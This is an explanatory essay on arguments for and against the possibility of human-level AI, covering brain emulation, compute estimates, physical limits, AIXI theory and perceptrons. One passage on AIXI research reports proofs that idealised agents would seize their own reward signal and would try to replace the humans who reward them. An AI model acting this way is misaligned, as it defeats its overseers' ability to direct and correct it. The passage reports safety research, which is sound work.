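1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
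3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent "defeaters", there will be AI before long.

Here, "machine" means any system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, such as a heart or a kidney, and "before long" means within centuries.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that the brain is an ordinary computer. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and they argue that human mathematicians can recognise truths that such rules cannot prove. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he points out that his argument would still hold if they were right. Penrose attributes the extra power to quantum processes in the brain, and engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same processes, though it would not be an ordinary computer. Anyone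 who rejects the first premise outright has to believe that part of the brain's work is not mechanical, which usually means believing in a non-physical mind.

John Searle and Ned Block object to the third premise because they think a system could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone. His approach is reasonable when the question is what AI could achieve, since a vaccine works whether or not its designer understood anything.

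Most of the difficulty is in the second premise. Chalmers supports it by claiming that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating these processes is enough to emulate any machine. Both are possibility claims, but the premise is an attainability claim, because it is about what people will be able to do within centuries. The only support for that timescale is the general progress of science and technology.

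The word "defeaters" also drew an objection. After Chalmers gave a talk on the argument, the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he let the word cover anything that might get in the way, so the argument amounted to saying that AI will come unless something stops it. In the published version, defeaters are only things that keep people from using an ability they already have, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. This answers the complaint, but Chalmers admits in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there. If it counts as a defeater, his conclusion could be true even if an emulation cost more than the whole world could pay.

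### How much detail a copy would need

The claim that computers can simulate any physical process is close to the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, which says that a Turing machine (an idealised ordinary computer with unlimited memory) can compute any function that a physical process can compute. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, is confident that the thesis is true but treats it as a postulate about the physical world rather than a theorem.

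The thesis doesn't limit the computing resources a simulation may need. Fox argues for it on the grounds that quantum computers can simulate any quantum system and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, but the second step can take exponentially more work. An exact description of n two-state quantum particles takes up to 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ particles, so an ordinary computer that stored its exact state in this way would have to be larger than the visible universe.

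The emulation argument therefore needs a coarser description to be good enough, perhaps one of neurons, their connections and the chemicals that act on them. The biological evidence for this is good, though physics doesn't guarantee it. Molecules in a warm brain collide constantly and at random, the brain replaces most of its proteins within weeks or months, and caffeine alters its chemistry, yet people can still think. They couldn't do so for long if thinking depended on the exact state of every particle. Small differences would grow, as they do in chaotic systems, and make a copy's thoughts drift away from the original's, but the copy would still think like a person.

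Finding the right coarse description could be very hard in practice. In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The diagram doesn't give the strength of each connection, and thirty years later nobody could reproduce the worm's full behaviour from it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. However, AI developers may never have to copy neurons, just as aeroplane designers never had to copy feathers. Emulation matters to the argument because it is one route to machine intelligence that physics seems to allow, even if nobody ever uses it.

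### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

The most sustained argument against this reasoning is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by the mathematician Landgrebe and the philosopher Smith. They accept that the mind is physical, but argue that a computer can only run mathematical models and that nobody can adequately model a *complex system*, meaning one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states. The brain is such a system, so they conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with human-level ability across the board) is impossible.

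Landgrebe and Smith have made the argument in several forms. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they applied it to conversation, which they said no mathematical model can capture and any AGI would have to master. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compared the best a machine can do with a weather forecast, which emulates the weather only in part. The comparison supports their opponents equally well. An AGI only has to respond sensibly, whereas a forecaster has to predict the weather on a particular day. A weather model can meet the looser standard, because it can produce realistic storms even when it gets the days wrong.

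The version in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) is the most mathematical. It relies on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which a player's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth has risen about 130-fold, while the typical player has 0.5% of the original stake.

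Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning. Training reduces a program's average error on past examples, and the theory guarantees good results on new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the past ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, the future will always differ from the training data, so low training error doesn't guarantee good results on new examples.

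Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but a program can work well without one. Non-ergodicity alone also doesn't make a system impossible to model, because Peters's gamble is non-ergodic and a few lines of code can calculate everything about it. They say that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. If so, some other property must make the brain impossible to model, and they would have to prove that it rules out every model good enough for AGI.

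Human beings are an even more awkward case for Landgrebe and Smith, who say the brain responds well to new situations without any preparation. The brain too has learned only from the past, its own or its ancestors', so at least one physical system copes with a changing world without the guarantee that machines lack. An early reply, Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), raised the question of what allows people to overcome the supposed limits, and it still needs an answer. Evolution also produced the brain without using a mathematical model.

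In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith make three objections to the argument that brains are physical and therefore computable. First, they object that the principle behind the argument, a strong form of the physical Church–Turing thesis due to the physicist David Deutsch, is a conjecture. That is correct and a reason to be less than certain, but it is not evidence that the principle is false. Second, they object that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state of 10²⁶ particles and their environment. This matters only if no coarser description would be enough. Third, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But a person also follows only one path and can't predict an open environment. If an exact simulation would do what a brain does, it would have human-level ability, and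 machine intelligence is possible.

They write that simulation "in principle" is compatible with their view that people will never obtain the necessary models. That view concerns what people can attain, yet they claim as a universal conclusion that no machine will ever achieve AGI. Such a strong claim about a limit needs a proof, and their evidence concerns today's mathematics.

This is Rapaport's main criticism in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He distinguishes an "epistemic cannot", meaning that nobody knows a method, from a "logical cannot", meaning that no method can exist. Alan Turing established a logical cannot when he proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite that proof as a model of what they mean by impossibility, but they offer no proof of their own. They rely instead on the opinions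 of Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. Rapaport replies that physicists could once have said the same about planetary motion, which nobody could analyse until Newton and Leibniz invented calculus.

Rapaport also thinks Landgrebe and Smith set the standard too high. People drive imperfectly, miss puns and sometimes respond badly in an emergency, so a machine with an imperfect model of the world could still perform within the human range. He is not enthusiastic about current systems and doubts that neural networks alone will be enough. Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument does not depend on perfection, because nobody can model even how a parrot handles a new situation at any level of exactness. This answers the charge of perfectionism, but they also accept that large language models are partial models of a complex system,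 so how far a partial model can go is a question for experiment.

Defenders of AI sometimes overreach too. Some infer that a neural network could represent intelligent behaviour, and so achieve it, because a well-known theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as required. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem doesn't show that training on a finite amount of data would ever find the right network.

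### What benchmarks show

The 2026 paper also criticizes the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI developers report scores. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real faults in open-source software. Top models scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

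Both problems are real, but memorised answers inflate scores while faulty tests lower them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and 59.4% of 138 is 82. If a model could pass none of these 82 without having memorised the answers, the highest score possible without memorisation would be about 84%, not far above the scores then reported for leading models.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast this with SWE-bench Pro, which draws on code that was never public. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. A score from 2025 is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

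They also predict that tests with fresh, withheld data will show that machines can't cope with material absent from their training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists results from 2026 that bear on this prediction: an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Many such results are developers' own claims, and DeepMind is a developer too. But many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A system can't correctly prove something nobody had proved before by recalling a published answer, and a test-writer's mistake can't make Lean accept an invalid step. Human experts still have to confirm that the formal statement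 means what its author says and that the result is new.

The strong form of the prediction already looks wrong, at least in mathematics. The results don't refute the wider thesis, because Landgrebe and Smith are mainly concerned with open-ended situations, whereas mathematics has fixed rules and a translated program can be compared with the original. They also accept that flawed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible. So their argument doesn't refute the claim that machine intelligence is possible, though they reasonably point out that high test scores alone don't show general ability.

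### How much computation a brain is worth

Even if a machine can do what a brain does, it may need more computing power than anyone can afford. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how many *FLOP/s*, or basic arithmetic operations per second, would be enough to match the brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. The one he trusts most counts the brain's signals. It assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), that each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and that a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these ranges gives a total between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

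Carlsmith also considered scaling up from parts of the brain that existing programs can imitate, such as the retina, and looked briefly at how much information the brain moves. Another method uses the physical limits discussed below. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He warned that the calculations are rough and the science is unsettled.

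The cost of the hardware varies enormously across this range. In 2020 a V100, a chip often used for AI, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. Ten of them would supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $100,000, but 10²¹ FLOP/s would take ten million chips and $100 billion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, which would reduce the $100 billion to about $9 billion by 2026. These figures exclude the memory and connections needed to run the chips at full speed.

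The estimates also assume that the right software exists, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. In machine learning, developers create it by training, which can take far more computation than running the result. One image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, 400 times Carlsmith's central estimate, but nobody knew how to make it do everything a person can.

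### Room above human level

The brain doesn't prove that anything more able than a brain is possible. According to The New Atlantis, Chalmers says that emulation is not an "extendible method", meaning that it doesn't lead to anything better. A perfect copy of an average brain would have average ability, and people could make the copy without knowing how to improve it. Unlike brains, software can run faster on better hardware and can be copied exactly, along with everything it has learned. Largely for these reasons, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least when many systems work together. Chalmers doesn't count greater speed alone as greater intelligence, but a thousand tireless copies of a good engineer would still get more done than one.

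People who expect much more than this often point out how far the brain is from the limits of physics. One limit comes from *Landauer's principle*, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. A one-bit memory can be in either of two states, and erasing it leaves only one. This lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is

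1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

A brain that used all of its 20 watts for erasure could therefore erase at most 20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits per second.

Carlsmith uses this limit to estimate the most computation that a replacement for the brain could need. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10²¹ operations per second. He finds the conclusion plausible but doesn't consider the method conclusive. One gap is that, in theory, a computation need not erase bits. Another is that a process that uses little energy in the brain might take a lot of computation to simulate digitally.

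The same limit applies to machines. An efficient computer that erased 1,000 bits per arithmetic operation could perform at most 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 20 watts at body temperature, about 7,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A data centre can draw millions of times more power than 20 watts.

A much higher limit applies to the speed of computation. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can switch between fully distinct states at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. By Einstein's E = mc², one kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To reach that rate, Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would have to use all its mass-energy for computation, which would make it resemble a nuclear explosion.

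Both figures are claims about limits, so they don't show that any device can come close to those limits. Fugaku is better evidence that machines can out-compute a brain, because people have already built it.

Ability doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to computation. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so searching every line one turn deeper takes about 35 times as much work, and a machine a million times faster could search fewer than four turns deeper in the same time. At noughts and crosses, more computation doesn't help a player that already makes no mistakes. On a practical problem, a faster machine may spend longer waiting for data.

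Diminishing returns don't make superhuman ability impossible. Chess and Go programs beat every human player. But the bounds on energy and speed don't show how far AI could surpass people in medicine or politics. Genewein and colleagues say that if effective computing power keeps growing exponentially, AI ability could grow linearly, exponentially or at any rate in between.

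## AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computation

Physics limits how much a machine can compute, but even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to learn about its surroundings from experience. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined such a machine mathematically and named it AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, so people mostly use it to argue that if even this agent can't do something, no real AI can. That argument works only if AIXI is the best possible agent, and Hutter later helped show that which agent counts as best depends on a choice the theory leaves open.

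### How AIXI chooses an action

In this theory an agent takes an action, receives an observation and a *reward* (a number between 0 and 1), then acts again. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter, gives the example of a player who guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. A player who doesn't know whether the coins are fair has to find out from the results.

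AIXI begins with no knowledge of its environment. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines its behaviour by a formula that amounts to four steps:

1. Treat every computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards as a possible environment.
2. Give a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard every program whose output differs from what the agent has actually observed. This is Bayes' rule for hypotheses that make definite predictions. Environments that involve chance need no separate treatment, because a weighted mixture of programs can represent them.
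4. For every possible plan, add up the future reward it would earn under each remaining program, average the totals by weight, and take the first action of the best plan.

Suppose an agent faces two buttons and considers only three programs. A 5-bit program always rewards pressing the left button, a 6-bit program always rewards pressing the right, and an 8-bit program rewards the left on the first press and the right from then on. Their weights are 1/32, 1/64 and 1/256, a ratio of 8:4:1. The left button therefore has a 9/13 chance of giving a reward on the first press, or about 69%. If the agent presses it and receives a reward, the 6-bit program is ruled out, and the chance that the left button will give a reward again is 8/9. If the second press gives no reward, only the 8-bit program remains and the agent switches to the right button.

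AIXI does this with all programs at once. In symbols, its action at time t is

aₜ = arg max over aₜ of Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where e is what the agent receives at each step (an observation and a reward r), m is the last step it cares about, and q runs over the programs that would produce the whole history. The alternating sums and maxima describe planning: the agent averages over what the environment might do and picks the best response to each outcome. Planning matters when the best action pays nothing at first. *Universal Intelligence* has a game in which an agent at the bottom of a playground slide earns a little by resting and nothing by climbing, but more than five times as much over two turns if it climbs and slides down. An agent that looks only one step ahead never chooses to climb.

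The weights favour simple explanations, a form of Occam's razor. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. The program for "add two" is shorter, so AIXI would give much more weight to 10.

### Solomonoff's error bound

Ray Solomonoff proposed these weights in 1964 for prediction alone. In *Solomonoff induction*, the predictor sees a sequence of bits and gives a probability for the next one, using all programs that fit the sequence so far. Its accuracy depends on the *Kolmogorov complexity* (K) of the sequence's true source, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that source. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short loop can print them, whereas almost every long random string has no description much shorter than itself.

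Solomonoff proved that the total expected squared error, added up over an unlimited future, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) K,

apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the source. For a sequence without any randomness, the proof takes a few lines. The shortest program alone gives the true sequence a weight of 2^(−K), so the predictor's probability for the whole sequence can't be lower than that. This probability is the product of the probabilities p₁, p₂, … that the predictor gave to each correct bit. Taking logarithms gives Σ −ln pₜ ≤ K ln 2. Since (1 − p)² is never more than −½ ln p, the squared errors (1 − pₜ)² add up to at most half of K ln 2.

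For K = 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the bound is 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347. The predictor could be wrong by 0.5 at most about 1,390 times, or by 0.1 at most about 35,000 times, however long the sequence runs. Over a million bits, the mean squared error is at most 0.00035, so the typical error is less than two percentage points. But the bound doesn't determine when the errors happen. A short program can print zeros for a billion steps and then do something else, and no predictor could forecast the change.

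The bound is also close to the best that any predictor could guarantee. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, notes that by a counting argument, any predictor must make a number of errors proportional to K in most environments. Across all 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, for example, any predictor makes 500 mistakes on average, because each guess is wrong for half of the possible continuations. More than 99.9% of these strings have a K of at least 990. Solomonoff's method makes at most about 1,000 mistakes on such a string, so no other method can improve on that guarantee by much more than a factor of two, even with unlimited computation.

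Hutter proved no similar bound for AIXI, because none can hold for an agent that acts. A predictor still sees the next bit after a mistake, but an agent's mistake can be permanent. For example, in one environment the left door might lead to full reward forever and the right door to none, while in another the doors are swapped. An agent that always goes left gets no reward in the second environment, one that always goes right gets none in the first, and one that tosses a coin fails half the time in each.

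### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there. *Universal Intelligence* limits this total to 1 in each environment, so that the score stays finite.

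The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to write as a program, perfect chess adds less than 10^(−300) to the score. A program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random would score higher. Legg and Hutter accept this result, which is reasonable for a measure of generality. They also accept that humans may not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in handling human senses. The measure gives so much weight to very simple environments that an agent could score high without being good at anything people care about.

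AIXI has the highest possible score almost by definition, because the measure weights environments in the same way as AIXI does. The result compares methods of learning, and Genewein and colleagues point out that a more specialised method could still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. They also stress that AIXI doesn't earn the most reward in every environment. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player would say yes without hesitation, but the thirteenth yes gets the player shot, so a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive when the intelligent one wouldn't.

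### How researchers have used AIXI

Muehlhauser and Hibbard's paper appeared in the computer science journal *Communications of the ACM* in September 2014, according to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2014). Muehlhauser was then the director of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser and Hibbard call the study of agents like AIXI exploratory engineering, but admit that this stretches Drexler's definition. They exclude AIXI itself, because no computer could run it, and use variants that assume the environment contains a finite amount of information. They also say that the results they describe don't depend on infinite computation.

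Those results mostly concern safety. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take control of their own reward signal if they could, like the laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their brains until they stopped eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent whose reward comes from people would try to replace them with a more reliable source of reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard also describe remedies. Hibbard proposed defining an agent's goals in terms of its internal model of the world rather than its incoming reward, which works if the agent starts with some knowledge of its environment. Dewey suggested agents that learn what their designers value.

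These are useful warnings about a type of design. They show that an agent can maximise its reward signal without doing the intended task, and a more capable agent has more ways to do this. But whether a particular AI would behave like this depends on its capabilities and training. A weak agent may never discover how to reach its reward signal, and a system trained in another way may not maximise reward at all.

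Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the upper end of a scale. They place human-level AI further down and define superintelligence as a system that outperforms, for example, tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Legg, Hutter and Orseau co-wrote the paper, so it is partly an assessment by the theory's founders of their own work. Genewein and colleagues write that practical methods that work at scale remain "elusive" and that the theory hasn't been the main source of recent progress in AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide plans for a car engine.

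AIXI is less useful as a benchmark than the efficiency limit for heat engines. An engineer can calculate that limit from two temperatures, measure a real engine and see how much room is left for improvement. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score or the exact score of any real system, so calling AIXI the top of the scale doesn't show whether today's systems, or human beings, are near the top or the bottom.

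### No computer can run it

AIXI is *uncomputable*, however fast computers become, because it depends on which programs fit its experience, and no general method can determine this. A short program that has run for a year without producing the next observation may be about to produce it or may run forever. Turing proved that no program can decide which in every case.

Hutter proposed a computable version of AIXI called AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its own future reward, then runs the programs that pass and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter claims that AIXI*tl* is, in a sense he defines, more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits on time and length. But each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. For programs of 200 bits, about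 25 characters of text, 2^l is 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Even if each program needed just one step, a one-kilogram computer running at the maximum speed physics allows would take about a century to make a single decision.

In principle, a much simpler program can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation during its first k steps. If rewards count for 5% less with each step, for example, everything after step 100 makes up only about 0.6% of the total, so a table for 100 steps is nearly enough. If the agent can receive four different signals at each step, that table needs more than 10⁵⁹ entries. The table exists mathematically, so the proof shows that a computable agent could nearly match AIXI's score, but no computer could store the table and nobody knows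 how to fill it in.

Although AIXI is uncomputable, a limit on what it can achieve also applies to a real agent, provided that the limit covers the real agent's situation. For example, unlimited computation doesn't help a program guess fair coin tosses, so no real program can do better than chance on average.

### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The theory uses a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and each such machine has its own language. Any of these machines can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program of fixed length. Changing machines therefore changes both K and Solomonoff's error bound by at most a constant. Theorists hoped that the choice of machine would matter as little for AIXI.

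Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of universal machine can matter enormously. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, they construct a machine on which AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from this behaviour will bring zero reward forever. As long as the agent conforms, it observes exactly what it would in an ordinary environment, so it gets no evidence against this belief. It would have to depart from the behaviour to learn that the belief is false.

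The proof gives the threatening environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of ε/2. If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure of the threat. Even if disobedience earned the maximum reward of 1 in every other environment, its expected value would be only about 0.0099. The agent therefore conforms as long as the expected value of conforming is at least 0.01. In a game that rewards correctly predicted bits, such an AIXI could keep predicting only a third of them correctly, while random guessing would get half right.

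In this example, even such a perverse machine can imitate the ordinary machine with just seven extra bits, so the additive constant is small. An additive constant that seems harmless in a theorem about prediction can still keep an agent that chooses actions from ever trying the better option.

The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness because it uses the same weights. For any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, some choice of machine gives a score close to the maximum, and some choice gives AIXI itself a score close to the minimum. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every agent, because for any two agents that behave differently, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second at the point where their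 actions first differ.

Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, so a rule for choosing a natural one would solve the problem, but they know of none. We could require short translations to and from a standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard machine. In 2010 the mathematician Markus Müller tried to avoid the choice by weighting each machine according to how easily the others can simulate it, but he found that no stable set of weights exists.

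Another reply is to make the agent explore more, as the modified agent BayesExp does. It learns to perform optimally on average over time in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. But it has to take actions that, by its own calculations, are dangerous or lose a lot of reward. It can also meet this standard of optimality by falling into a trap, because acting optimally is easy once it can't escape. AIXI is still guaranteed, on any machine, to learn to predict the results of the behaviour it actually follows, but it may never learn what it would have gained by acting differently.

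*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic criticism of the preference for simplicity, rejecting Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. Some preference is unavoidable, because infinitely many hypotheses can't all have equal weights that add up to one. Critics therefore can't reasonably object that a prior favours some hypotheses, but they can ask why it should favour short programs in one particular language. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources. This is sensible advice for training an AI, but it relies on facts about the actual world, which AIXI was supposed not to need.

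The history of these results suggests that experts can take years to find a mistake in this kind of argument, even when finding it requires no experiment. In 2007 *Universal Intelligence* stated that AIXI performs optimally wherever a general agent can, including in simple gambling problems. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of machine can leave AIXI stuck on a poor option in one of these problems. They found this by re-examining an assumption that had seemed harmless.

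### An agent outside its world

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI. It can't correctly represent a world that physically contains its own computer or a second AIXI. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment exchange signals but have separate, private memories. Nothing in the environment can switch the agent off, read its thoughts or corrupt its data, except to the extent that this shows up in the signals.

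Real machines are part of the world they act in. Muehlhauser and Hibbard report another finding by Orseau and Ring, that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, then in some situations the simplest agent that acts at random can beat the most intelligent agent that doesn't. AIXI's score is an upper limit for any rule that turns past observations into actions, in environments that respond only to those actions. The theorem doesn't apply if the outcome also depends on how much heat the agent's computer gives off, or on whether a rival can read its code.

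According to Genewein and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other universal agents. Other theorists have worked on the same problem with different mathematical tools, such as *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that consult the oracle. This work answers the objection that the theory can't describe such agents at all. But the extended theory is still about ideal agents, and the paper repeats the warning that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally.

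### Approximations, from Pac-Man to language models

The best-known attempt to build something like AIXI is a program that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict from recent history, and exhaustive planning with random samples of possible futures. Muehlhauser and Hibbard report that the program could play Pac-Man and other simple games, and that some experts doubted that approximating AIXI would lead to human-level AI. The program's success at these games shows that the approach works on a small scale, but gives almost no evidence about how well it would work in an environment as complex as a hospital.

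Genewein and colleagues cite later results, from 2023 and 2026, which suggest that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does with less need for explicit planning. They also cite a 2024 argument that training a large neural network to predict varied data could, in principle, approach Solomonoff's ideal. Large language models learn mainly by predicting text, so on this view their training is a rough, limited version of universal prediction. Developers could then add planning, as they do when they let a model search through possible solutions or use tools.

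This gives some theoretical reason to expect broad ability from prediction, and language models have proved far more general than the Pac-Man program. But engineers developed them largely without AIXI's help, and theorists worked out most of the connection afterwards. The "in principle" claim also depends on a large enough network and a training method that finds the right settings, and most of the practical difficulty is there. Genewein and colleagues call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and note that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

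### Which limits apply to real machines

The limits on prediction are the most secure part of the theory. No AI, however fast, can predict most sources of complexity K without making a number of errors roughly proportional to K, and the choice of machine hardly affects this result. Acting also has a firm limit, since Leike and Hutter cite a 2011 proof that no agent's performance can converge to the best possible in every computable environment. The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would succeed in any world is therefore wrong, even if the AI has unlimited computation. AIXI's position as the most intelligent agent is much less secure, because it holds only for a chosen machine and a world that responds to nothing but the agent's actions.

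Genewein and colleagues list further limits on a superintelligence. Computation has physical limits, experiments that nobody can simulate accurately must be run in real time, and building things uses time, energy and materials. Measurements have finite precision, which restricts what anyone can predict or control. Some mathematical questions have no general method of solution, and others become impractically slow to solve as they grow, though often only in the hardest cases, and good approximate answers may take much less computation. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

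AIXI is even less help with claims about what people can achieve, because it ignores limits on time, energy and memory. The error bound has a similar gap. To turn 347 into a forecast about a real problem, someone would need to know K for that problem, which no general method can calculate, and have an algorithm that comes close to the bound on hardware they can afford. Genewein and colleagues think current methods might reach superintelligence, but any date for it has to come from evidence about computing power, algorithms and data, because AIXI's equations don't describe how quickly these will improve.

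## Proofs that learning machines cannot reach human ability

The limits on AIXI apply to people as well as machines, so they can't show that a machine must fall short of a person. Some researchers have tried to prove that machines that learn from examples must fall short. Their theorems are about mathematically defined tasks, and whether they limit real machines depends on how closely the defined task resembles the real one.

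### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple images. Newspapers reported the US Navy's hope that later versions would walk, talk and be conscious. The machine's basic component, a *threshold unit*, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold θ and 0 if it doesn't. The unit learns by adjusting its weights after each mistake. If any setting of the weights sorts the examples correctly, this procedure will find one.

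In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT asked when such a setting exists. The simplest task without one is *exclusive-or*, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so θ > 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ ≥ θ.
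- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

The two middle conditions add up to w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be more than θ, which contradicts the last condition. More training can't help, because no correct weights exist.

A second layer solves the problem. An "or" unit has weights of 1 and a threshold of 1, so it outputs 1 if either input is 1. An "and" unit has the same weights and a threshold of 2, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. A final unit subtracts the "and" output from the "or" output and has a threshold of 1, so it outputs 1 exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0.

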